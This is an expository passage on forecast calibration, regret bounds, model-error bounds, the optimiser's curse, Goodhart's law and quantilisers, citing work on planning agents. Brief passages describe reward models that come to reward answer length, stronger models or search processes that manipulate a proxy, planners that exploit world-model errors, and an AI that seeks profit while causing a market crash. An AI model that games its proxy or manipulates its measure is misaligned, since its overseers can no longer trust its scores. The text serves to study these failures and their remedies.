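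Small forecast errors rarely change the choice, and the loss is small when they do. Suppose the true probability of frost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the grower's forecast is always 0.02 too low. The grower then chooses wrongly only when the true probability is between 0.2 and 0.22 or between 0.6 and 0.62. This happens on 4% of nights, with an average loss of 0.5 on each, or 0.02 per night overall. If the forecast is instead always 0.2 too low, the grower chooses wrongly on 40% of nights and loses an average of 5 on each, or 2 per night overall, so a tenfold increase in the error increases the overall loss a hundredfold. In a valley where the true probability is usually close to 0.2, small errors would change the choice more often.

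### Calibration

The grower can't check a forecast of 0.3 against a single night, because frost either comes or it doesn't. But over many nights, the grower can compare forecasts with frequencies. Forecasts are calibrated if, for every number q, frost comes on a fraction q of the nights with a forecast of q. The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error,

ECE = (1/T) × Σ n(q) × |q − m(q)/n(q)|,

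where T is the number of nights, n(q) is the number with a forecast of q, and m(q) is the number of those that had frost. It is the average gap between a forecast and the frequency that goes with it.

Forecasts are calibrated exactly when no one who acts on them could gain by reinterpreting them. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra (1997). Suppose a weather service forecasts a 0.1 chance of frost on 100 nights and frost comes on 30 of them. A grower who trusts the forecast does nothing and averages a payoff of 70, while one who reads "0.1" as 0.3 runs the sprinklers and averages 75. If frost had come on only 10 of the nights, doing nothing would have been the best choice, and reinterpreting the forecast would not have helped.

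Conversely, any gap between forecast and frequency costs someone money in some decision. Suppose frost comes on half the nights with a forecast of 0.3. The grower with sprinklers loses nothing from this error. But a neighbour who can pay 40 for a contract that pays 100 in a frost turns it down, because he uses the forecast to value it at 30 when it is worth 50. The same kind of loss occurs whenever the forecast and the frequency differ and the contract's price falls between the values they imply.

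### Regret from trusting a forecast

Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, measure such losses by swap regret. This is the most an agent could have gained per round by consistently replacing each action with some other action:

swap regret = max over φ of (1/T) × Σ [u(φ(aₜ), yₜ) − u(aₜ, yₜ)].

Here aₜ is the action the agent took in round t, yₜ is what happened, u is the agent's utility, and φ is a rule that assigns a replacement to each action. On the 100 nights above, the rule "run the sprinklers whenever you did nothing" gains 5 a night, so the grower's swap regret is 5. External regret, which is weaker, compares the agent's choices with taking one fixed action in every round.

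Swap regret in a single decision problem can miss some miscalibration, because it allows only one replacement for each action, applied on every night the action was taken. Suppose the service forecasts 0.3 on half the nights and 0.5 on the other half, but the true frost frequencies are 0.1 and 0.7. The grower runs the sprinklers every night. Frost comes on 40% of nights, and no other single action would do better, so swap regret is zero. But a grower who responded to the two forecasts separately would do nothing after the first and light the heaters after the second, gaining 5 a night. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, therefore use a stronger notion of regret that allows a different replacement for each forecast.

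Avoiding swap regret in one decision doesn't require full calibration. In the last example, the average forecast on nights with sprinklers was 0.4, which matched the overall frequency. Decision calibration requires this kind of match separately for each action that the forecasts lead to. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves that if decision calibration holds to within ε, swap regret is at most 2L|A|ε, where |A| is the number of actions and L limits how quickly payoffs change with the outcome. To aim for decision calibration, a forecaster has to know which decisions people will base on the forecasts.

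A forecaster who doesn't know which decisions people will base on the forecasts can try to limit everyone's loss at once. In *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, Hu and Wu (2024) define the Calibration Decision Loss as the largest average gain, across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1, from replacing each forecast with how often the event happened when that forecast was given. In their example, it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 0.6, so the calibration error is 0.2. Someone who carries an umbrella when rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change when they carry it. Someone who should carry one whenever the chance of rain is above 0.3 does lose, because they carry it on the 0.4 days, when the chance is only 0.2.

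If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Calibration Decision Loss is at most twice the expected calibration error. A forecast that is wrong by e changes each action's expected payoff by at most e, so someone who acts on it loses at most 2e. Averaging this bound over all the forecasts gives the result.

### Almost calibrated forecasts

In Hartline, Wu and Yang's *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025), a service forecasts a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days, and those days are always dry. On the other half it forecasts 49.99%, and it always rains. Changing each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would make the service perfectly calibrated, since it would then forecast 50% every day. But someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day.

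The example also shows that the factor of two above is necessary. The calibration error is 0.5001, but reinterpreting the forecasts would raise the person's payoff from 0 to 1. Hartline and colleagues state the bound without the factor of two, a version that their own example violates.

Hartline and colleagues propose adding random noise to the forecasts. With enough noise, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can no longer distinguish a forecast of 50.01% from one of 49.99%. The person carries it about half the time in either case and is right about half the time, as they would be with a constant forecast of 50%. If the original forecasts are an average distance ε from calibrated ones, the noise can reduce the calibration error to the order of √ε. Hartline and colleagues prove that, in sequential forecasting, no method of adjusting such forecasts without seeing the outcomes can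 guarantee an error of a smaller order. A distance of 0.0001 can therefore still mean an error of around 0.01 for people making decisions.

Calibration Decision Loss is also hard to measure from records. If a perfectly calibrated service gives a slightly different number every night, such as 0.3127 then 0.3128, someone looking back can reinterpret each number as 0 or 1 to match what happened. In an example from Bairaktari and colleagues, this makes a calibrated service appear to cause a loss of at least 1/9, however long the record is. They propose that decision makers round forecasts before acting on them, so that many nights share the same number. They also give a measure that a forecaster can estimate from a sample, and that gives an upper bound on the loss for people who use forecasts in roughly this way.

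*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) sets a lower standard. It compares a forecaster with one who always gives the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. The U-calibration error is the largest regret anyone with bounded payoffs could have from using the forecasts instead of the base rate. Everyone's external regret becomes negligible per round over time if and only if this error does. Forecasts can meet this standard without being calibrated. Suppose frost comes on half of all nights, and a service forecasts 0.25 before every frost-free night and 0.75 before every frost. Everyone does at least as well with these forecasts as with the base rate, so the U-calibration error is zero, although people could do better by reading 0.25 as 0 and 0.75 as 1.

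### How quickly a forecaster can avoid these errors

In a harder version of the problem, an adversary chooses the outcomes. Each night, the forecaster announces a probability and the adversary simultaneously chooses frost or no frost, knowing the forecaster's method and all past forecasts. A forecaster who doesn't randomise can't be calibrated, because the adversary can work out each night's forecast and choose frost when the forecast is at most 0.5 and no frost when it is higher. The average calibration error is then at least 0.5. In 1998, Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises can keep the expected total error after T nights to the order of T^(2/3), so the average error per night shrinks towards zero.

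Yuval Dagan and colleagues lowered the exponent below 2/3 in 2025, but did not specify by how much. They also proved that no forecaster can reduce it below about 0.544. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, give the first explicit value below 2/3, about 0.663. They prove that a suitable forecaster exists but do not give an efficient way to compute the forecasts. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient method that also improves on 2/3.

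Forecasters can do better on the measures that concern decisions:

| Error | Growth of the total over T rounds |
|---|---|
| Classical calibration error | between T^0.544 and T^0.663 |
| Calibration Decision Loss | between √T and √T × log T |
| U-calibration error | √T |
| Smooth calibration error | √T |

Hu and Wu obtained the upper bound on Calibration Decision Loss. Someone who changes action at a single threshold loses only when a forecast and the observed frequency of the event under that forecast are on opposite sides of the threshold. If forecasts are multiples of 0.01 and each is off by less than 0.01, only the few closest to the threshold can cause a loss, while the classical calibration error adds up the gaps between forecast and frequency for all of them. Roth and Shi had already bounded every decision maker's swap regret at roughly √T, but their bound also grew with the number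 of actions.

Kleinberg and colleagues' forecaster achieves the √T rate for U-calibration. Squared calibration error is easier to limit, and *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration* (2025) gives a forecaster whose total squared error grows roughly like T^(1/3). But the known bound on decision loss depends on the square root of the average squared error, so this guarantees only that the loss per round shrinks like T^(−1/3). Hu and Wu's method guarantees a faster rate of about T^(−1/2).

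Smooth calibration error treats nearby forecasts as almost the same, so an overestimate at 0.51 can cancel an underestimate at 0.50. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, prove that no forecaster can beat the √T rate for this error. Fair coin tosses are not enough to prove this, because although the number of heads typically differs from T/2 by something like √T, a forecaster can cancel most of the accumulated error by slightly raising or lowering later forecasts. Ji and Gu's adversary makes heads more likely whenever there have been more heads than forecast. To cancel the surplus, the forecaster then has to overestimate at forecasts above 0.5 and underestimate at forecasts below it, which is itself miscalibration.

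These rates describe long-run growth and leave out constant factors. After a million rounds, T^0.663 is only about 5% smaller than T^(2/3), and √T × log T (natural logarithm) is still larger than either. A better rate therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller error over the number of rounds a grower could record.

*Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) reports that when forecasts cover many quantities at once, classical calibration can require a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Roth and Shi avoid this by limiting swap regret directly. With their method, total swap regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3) regardless of the number of quantities, if people change their behaviour gradually as the forecast changes and the forecaster knows the maximum number of actions available to anyone. However, the amount of computation still grows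 exponentially with the number of quantities.

### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but provides no help in telling one night from another. Suppose frost comes on 30% of nights. The table compares four services:

| Forecasts | Calibration part | Refinement part | Grower's average | After reinterpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 75 | 75 |
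| 0.1 on three quarters of nights, 0.9 on the rest (both accurate) | 0 | 0.09 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| 0.25 before no frost, 0.75 before frost | 0.0625 | 0 | 81 | 88 |
| 0 before no frost, 1 before frost | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |

The two middle columns add up to the average squared error of the forecasts, also called the Brier score. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of frost on nights with that forecast. The refinement part is the average squared error that would remain if every forecast matched that frequency, and it is smaller when the forecasts separate frosty nights from frost-free ones more clearly.

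Three of the services are calibrated, but their forecasts are worth very different amounts to the grower. The third service is miscalibrated, but the grower still earns 6 more per night with it than with the base rate. Its squared error is lower than the second service's, 0.0625 against 0.09, even though the grower earns less with it. When the forecast is 0.25, the grower runs the sprinklers on frost-free nights, which is an expensive mistake for this grower but might not matter to someone with different costs.

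The grower can correct the third service's forecasts using its record. In a simple method described by Foster and Hart, the grower's forecast each night is the frequency of frost on earlier nights when the service gave the same number. When the service gives 0.25, the grower would soon forecast 0. If the scoring rule changes gradually with the forecast, the grower's score approaches the best score anyone could get by reinterpreting the service's forecasts.

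The method can fail for decisions with a sharp threshold. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate, starting with a dry one, and a service gives the same forecast every day. A person starts with a forecast of 0.5 and carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 0.5. After an even number of days, it has rained on exactly half of them, so the person carries the umbrella and the next day is dry. After an odd number, it has rained on fewer than half, so the person leaves the umbrella at home and it rains. The person is wrong every day, although always carrying the umbrella would be right half the time. Foster and Hart show that a stronger method works for every bounded utility function. Its forecasts are calibrated separately for each combination of the service's forecast and the new forecast. In the long run, nobody can gain by reinterpreting the new forecasts or by also consulting the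 service.

### How errors build up over a long horizon

An agent's world model predicts what follows from a situation and an action. An agent that plans many steps ahead uses this model repeatedly, so small errors at each step can lead to a large error in its estimate of a policy's value. The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on exploration, bounds this error.

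Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps from now counts for γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The largest possible value is then 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ = 0.99. Let ρ be the largest error in the model's predicted rewards. Let δ be the largest transition error, which we find by adding up the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of each possible next situation. For example, if the crop is certain to survive the night and the model gives it a 99% chance, δ is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If V is a policy's true value and V̂ its value in the model, the lemma states that

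|V − V̂| ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γδ/(2(1 − γ)²).

The last term contains (1 − γ)² because a wrong transition can affect every later reward, and the model can make this mistake at every step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this counts some errors more than once. They prove a better bound,

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ρ)/(1 − γ(1 − δ/2)).

With γ = 0.99 and exact rewards, the two bounds are:

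| Transition error δ | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.04 | 198 | 66.4 |

The bounds nearly agree for very small errors, but at δ = 0.04 the original bound is useless, because every policy is worth between 0 and 100.

Lobel and Parr's proof tracks how much the true and predicted futures overlap. The overlap of two probability distributions is the sum, over all situations, of the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if no situation is possible under both. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ/2 of the overlap, so after t steps at least (1 − δ/2)ᵗ remains. With δ = 0.02, at least about 37% remains after 100 steps. The original argument instead adds 0.01 to its bound on misplaced probability at each step, so after 200 steps the bound is 200%, even though at most 100% can be misplaced.

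The rewards of the two futures differ by at most ρ where the futures overlap and by at most 1 elsewhere, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. Adding up the discounted differences over all future steps gives the better bound.

No smaller bound is possible in general. Suppose the grower's trees survive every night and yield a reward of 1 each time, but the model includes a 1% chance each night that they die for good. With a discount factor of 0.99, their true value is 100 and their modelled value is about 50.3, an error of about 49.7. The model's mistake has the same effect as lowering the discount factor to 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801.

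The error is so large because the model wrongly predicts permanent damage. If it instead predicted a 1% chance each night that the trees would lose only the next night's reward and then recover, the transition error would be the same, but the value would be off by only about 1. A model's accuracy at each step is therefore not enough to determine how far off its estimate of a long plan's value will be.

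These bounds apply to one policy at a time. An agent that uses the model to choose a policy can lose up to twice as much, because it may underestimate the best policy and overestimate another, just as one choice can lose 2e. The loss is at most about 18 out of 100 when δ = 0.002, but when δ = 0.02 the limit rises to 99.5, which rules out almost nothing. The doubled bound may be too high, because Lobel and Parr proved tightness only for the error in valuing a single policy.

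### Separating reward errors from prediction errors

A planning agent can mispredict events or the rewards they bring. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) separates these two errors for AI systems that learn a policy from simulated experience. In these systems, one learned model generates the simulated events and another assigns rewards to them.

They assume that each situation and action has only one possible result, and measure the prediction error as the largest distance d between the predicted and actual next situations. Let F limit how much a small change in the situation or action can change the next situation, and let R limit how much it can change the reward. Let K limit how much a change in the situation can change the policy's action. If ρ is again the largest reward error, then

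|V − V̂| ≤ ρ/(1 − γ) + γR(1 + K)d / [(1 − γ)(1 − γF(1 + K))].

Suppose γ = 0.99, R = 1, and the policy takes the same action in every situation, so K = 0. A reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in the policy's value. If F = 0.5, so that differences between situations at least halve at each step, a prediction error of 0.01 adds at most about 2. If F = 0.9, the same prediction error adds at most about 9, because earlier errors take longer to fade.

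The bound holds only if γF(1 + K) is below 1. In the example, F must therefore be below about 1.01, which rules out environments where small differences grow quickly. The limit on F is lower for policies that react to the situation, at about 0.505 when K = 1. What happens beyond this limit is an open question.

The bound held in all 525 simulated cases that Timor and colleagues checked. In the median case it was about 65 times the actual error, though in a few it was almost exact. It is therefore usually a poor estimate of the error. Its main use is to show which kind of error matters more and so which data to collect. For example, when reward labels become cheaper, the best mix of data contains a larger share of them.

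In one training method, random reward errors that average to zero make learning noisier, but developers can reduce this noise by running more simulations. If the reward model consistently overrates some actions, however, it can push the policy in the wrong direction no matter how many simulations they run.

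## Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

An agent that takes the option with the highest estimated value will usually get less than it expected, even if its estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) illustrates this with three options that are all truly worth 0. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than it expected.

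Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse. It grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly:

| Number of equally good options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

The errors don't have to be normal. As before, let a be the option the agent takes and b the best one, with true values V and estimates V̂. Then

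V̂(a) − V(a) ≥ V̂(a) − V(b) ≥ V̂(b) − V(b).

The first step holds because b is worth at least as much as a, and the second holds because a has the highest estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages 0, so the first averages at least 0. Ben-Haim (2019) gives this proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*.

Errors that the options share cause less overestimation of the chosen option than independent errors do. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If the errors always match, the average overestimate is 0. A grower whose only mistake is a wrong frost probability is closer to the case where the errors match.

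The curse also weakens when the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit. Smith and Winkler considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but an error in their simulation made the disappointment look much too small. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction:

| Separation Δ | Average overestimate, as first printed | Average overestimate, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
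|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old figures are still in circulation, and Ben-Haim's notes reprint them.

In a plan with several choices, the overestimates can add up. *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026) describes a decision tree in which chance determines the agent's situation and the agent then picks the better-looking of two options. Averaging over the situations doesn't remove the bias, because the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high in every one of them. Backward induction has the same bias. If a plan has ten steps, with two equally good actions at each step and independent errors of standard deviation 1, the agent will overestimate the plan's value by about 5.6 on average.

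### Optimism and selection

When a project costs more than planned, people often blame optimistic or dishonest estimates, but choosing the option with the best estimate also adds bias. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) separates the two effects. If four equally good options have estimates that are each 0.5 too high on average, the chosen option's estimate is 1.53 too high on average, and selection accounts for 1.03 of that. With ten options, selection accounts for about 75% of the total bias.

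Vilkkumaa and Liesiö applied their method to 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects from 2000 to 2014, each with up to 33 alternatives. In total, the chosen projects cost $2.77 billion more than estimated, and they attribute only about 24% of this overrun to systematic bias. If that is right, training or penalising the people who make the estimates would prevent only a minority of the overrun.

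The 24% figure depends on a statistical model, because nobody knows what the rejected alternatives would have cost. But an analyst who avoids this problem by studying only the chosen projects will tend to blame optimism for errors that selection caused.

### Inflated expectations and wrong choices

The optimiser's curse can inflate an agent's expectation without causing a wrong choice. If three options are all worth 0, no choice among them is a mistake, although an agent that borrows money against the expected 0.85 will have trouble repaying it. Gelman stresses that the curse concerns the agent's estimate of what it will get and doesn't imply that the agent is deciding badly. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the agent knows of no other difference between the options, choosing the one with the highest estimate is still the best it can do.

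When some estimates are noisier than others, taking them at face value can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the options an agent usually meets have true values with a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. It now has an estimate of 10 for option A, with a noise variance of 1, and an estimate of 12 for option B, with a noise variance of 9. Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by Bayesian methods before comparing them. If the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the corrected value is

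prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)] × (estimate − prior mean).

For option A this gives 5 + (4/5) × 5 = 9, and for option B it gives 5 + (4/13) × 7 = 7.15, so A now ranks above B. An agent that chose B by trusting its uncorrected estimate would expect 12 but get 7.15 on average, when A would have given it 9 on average.

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards the prior mean, and pulls noisier estimates further. Smith and Winkler describe the method as "disciplined skepticism". It removes the average disappointment if the prior and the noise variances are right. Among all the cases in which the agent calculates a corrected value of 9, the true values then average 9, so picking the highest corrected value introduces no further bias.

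The choice between A and B depends on the prior. B would stay ahead if the variance of the true values were above 19 instead of 4, because a value near 12 would then be less surprising, or if the prior mean were above 8.75. An agent can estimate the prior's mean and variance from records of similar options, but those records usually contain true values only for the options somebody chose, as with the infrastructure projects.

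The right correction can also be more complicated than pulling every estimate towards the mean. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which the true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. A measurement of 9 almost certainly comes from a true value of −1, because the alternative is 19. A measurement of −9.5 almost certainly comes from a true value of 0.5, so the agent should prefer the option that measured −9.5. Knowing how the errors arise lets the agent remove nearly all of them here, but Demski and Garrabrant note that such calculations are often intractable and assume a prior that includes the truth.

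Ben-Haim questions where the agent would get these probabilities and suggests a method that needs no prior. The agent sets a minimum acceptable value, then takes the option whose estimate can be off by the most, measured in multiples of its typical error, and still meet that minimum. The typical error is 1 for A and 3 for B. With a minimum of 8, A's estimate can be off by 2 times its typical error and B's by only 1.33 times, so the agent takes A. With a minimum of 10, A's estimate has no room for error, so the agent takes B. The choice depends on the minimum, which the agent must justify in some other way.

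### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it to control something. An agent relies on such a regularity whenever it optimises a proxy, which is a quantity it can measure or calculate, instead of its real goal. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can fail, following earlier work by David Manheim and Garrabrant.

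The optimiser's curse is an example of regressional Goodhart, which happens because the proxy matches the goal imperfectly. A basketball coach who picks players only by height will get a fairly good team, but not as good as you would expect from the players' heights, because the tallest people are rarely the best players.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy beyond the range where it tracks the goal. Suppose the grower's records cover only small heaters, and within that range more heat always saved more fruit. If the grower assumes the trend continues and buys the largest heater on the market, it may scorch the trees. Weak optimisation gives little warning of this, because every heater in the usual range works as expected.

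In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers in place of human judges. Informative answers may tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting the highest-scoring answers then produces longer answers that are no better.

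Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent manipulates the proxy. For example, if growers choose an adviser by the forecasts listed on the adviser's website, an adviser can list only the successful ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect adversarial Goodhart in its experiments, because the models were too weak to carry out such a strategy, but it warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. Demski and Garrabrant add that the adversary can also arise within an agent's own search, because a large enough set of plans or programs will include some that contain strategies for manipulating the proxy.

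In the regressional case, a better score usually still means a better option, but this can fail if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus a random error. If both the goal and the error are normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point on the measure adds half a point to the goal on average. But if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, so that extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, then among the highest scores the goal falls as the measure rises.

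Suppose options are worth 5 on average with a standard deviation of 2, and every estimate is exact except one in 1,000, which is too high by a random amount between 0 and 1,000. An agent that considers 10 options will usually see only exact estimates and get about 8 on average. An agent that considers 10,000 will see about ten inflated estimates and take the option with the most inflated one, which is worth only about 5 on average. If the agent corrected its estimates by assuming equally noisy normal errors, their order would not change and it would pick the same option. If it instead allowed for rare, enormous errors, it would treat an estimate of 900 as almost certainly a mistake.

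### Planners that exploit a model's errors

An agent that plans with a learned world model compares a very large number of action sequences, so it has many chances to find one that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one task, the agent must pass through a door between two rooms to reach the position shown in a goal image. The planner draws 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal. It then draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30, and repeats the process for 30 rounds.

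Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round of search. Across 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted results kept getting closer to the goal. The plan from round 30 failed on 52% of the problems that the plan from at least one round solved. A plan can look good because it works or because the model mispredicts its result, and a longer search finds more plans of the second kind.

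This happened in only some of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

Extremal Goodhart explains some of the failures, because some plans used larger actions than any in the training data. Restricting the planner to the usual range lowered the failure figure from 52% to 37%. But in a task where a robot arm moves a cube, only 3% of actions were outside that range, and the figure stayed at 16% under the restriction. There the planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. The model's predictions also gave little warning of failure. In the room task, the predicted distance from the goal was barely better than chance at distinguishing plans that would fail from plans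 that would work.

Tian and colleagues improved the planner by checking whether each plan's actions matched its forecast. A small network estimates the total of the actions that would lead from one predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises any plan whose actions don't add up to that total. This raised the success rate in the room task from 39% to 76%, while stopping the original search at its best round would have reached only 56%. Many of the failures came from training data in which the recorded positions didn't match the images. A model fine-tuned on corrected positions reached 82%, so the check recovered most of the lost success rate without anyone having to find the error in the data.

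Making a model more accurate doesn't necessarily prevent exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the true order is the reverse. A grower who forecasts a frost probability of 0.1 when the truth is 0.3 has such a model, because it ranks doing nothing above running the sprinklers. The paper proves that if an agent can choose any policy, including policies that change over time, the only unexploitable models are those that rank all policies correctly or rank them all equally. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that its model is unexploitable.

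However, the definition counts every reversal, including one between two almost equally good policies that the agent would never choose. The paper therefore also defines a relaxed form of exploitation and uses Lobel and Parr's bound on errors in a policy's value to derive a horizon within which this form cannot occur. A longer horizon greatly weakens what the bound can guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a transition error of 0.02, the bound guarantees the correct order of two policies if their modelled values differ by more than about 1.7 out of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.99 they must differ by more than 99 out of 100.

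### What the remedies assume and give up

The main remedies require different knowledge and have different costs:

| Remedy | What the agent needs | What it may give up |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | A good prior and the size of each estimate's error | Exceptional options, if the prior is too narrow |
| Penalty for uncertainty | A measure that is high where the estimates are wrong | Good options it knows little about |
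| Quantiliser | A trusted distribution of actions with a low average error | The very best options |

An agent that penalises uncertainty subtracts a multiple of the typical error from each estimate. With a multiple of 2, option A scores 10 − 2 = 8 and option B scores 12 − 6 = 6, so the agent takes A, as it would with shrinkage. But shrinkage raises low estimates, while a penalty lowers every estimate. Suppose the agent must instead choose between C, with an estimate of 2 and a typical error of 3, and D, with an estimate of 3 and a typical error of 1. Shrinkage gives C a value of 4.1 and D a value of 3.4, because C's low estimate is weak evidence that it is bad. The penalty gives them −4 and 1, so the agent takes D.

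In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a fixed set of records and can't try anything out during training. These methods usually simulate only a few steps ahead and penalise actions that are missing from the records. In theory they are a form of maximin, because they choose the policy that does best under the worst model that fits the data.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) question whether this caution is always worthwhile. Suppose the records cover only one of two slot machines, and that machine pays out half the time. A large enough penalty makes the agent play it forever. An agent that averages over the possible payout rates of the other machine will try it, then stay with whichever seems better. It loses a little if the other machine is worse, but gains much more if that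 machine is much better.

To apply this idea to simulated robots, Ni and colleagues trained 100 world models on the same records and drew one for each simulated run. They rewarded the policy for its average performance across the models, without a penalty. They also found that long simulated runs reduce overestimation. A run that stops early ends with an estimate of all later rewards, which tends to be too high. At a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only 8% after 256. The method routinely simulated 64 to 512 steps.

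| Group of tests | Average score without penalties | Best conservative method with a world model |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robot arm handling objects (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze, a walking robot in a maze (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The new method had the best average score yet reported on 7 of the 33 datasets, although it trailed the best conservative method in each group. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 7 datasets with medium-quality records and moderate variety, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality records and little variety. Adding a small penalty made almost no difference to the D4RL locomotion average, and a large one lowered it to 57.4. On one D4RL locomotion dataset, however, a penalty nearly doubled the score. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for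 each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which is common practice but impossible for someone who has only records.

These results show that planning hundreds of steps ahead can work without penalties, but the method still guards against model errors. It ends a simulated run when the 100 models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the records. This check compares separately trained models, whereas the scores that failed in Tian and colleagues' tests came from one model's predictions. Ending runs at a lower level of disagreement worsened the results, because the agent then relied more on its inflated estimates of later rewards.

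Quantilisers limit the damage in a different way. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's proposal for them. Its example is an AI system that is tasked with making money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution, such as the plans that human traders typically use, instead of taking the plan with the highest estimated profit. It keeps only the top fraction f by estimated profit and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

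Suppose a trusted distribution makes 1,000 plans equally likely, and one of them would cause a crash whose harm, 1,000 units, is left out of the estimates. If that plan also has the highest estimated profit, an agent that maximises will choose it. A quantiliser that samples from the top 10% has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it, so its average hidden harm is 10. In general, a quantiliser that samples from the top fraction f makes no plan more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If the average hidden harm under that distribution is c, the quantiliser's average is therefore at most c/f. This bound holds even if the agent does not know which plans are dangerous.

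This protection lowers the agent's estimated profits. If the estimates are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 plans is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, while the top 10% average about 1.75. But *When to use quantilization* reports Taylor's proof that quantilising gives the highest average estimated profit of any method that makes no plan more than 1/f times as likely as before.

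Demski and Garrabrant point out that it is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how anyone would measure its average error. Lowering f seems to improve results while raising the risk, possibly until the quantiliser suddenly fails. A quantiliser also has no special reason to keep quantilising when it modifies itself or builds another agent.

Long plans weaken the guarantee further. If an agent samples from the top 10% at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution, which makes the bound useless for costs that depend on the whole sequence. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy. It generalises a method for repeated games that assumes the hidden costs are independent. A plan that causes harm only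 through the combined effect of many steps would violate that assumption.

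## What maximising implies about an agent's behaviour

The losses in the last two sections came from errors in forecasts. An agent that forecasts accurately can still do things that nobody wants or expects, because it takes the action that ranks highest by its criterion alone.

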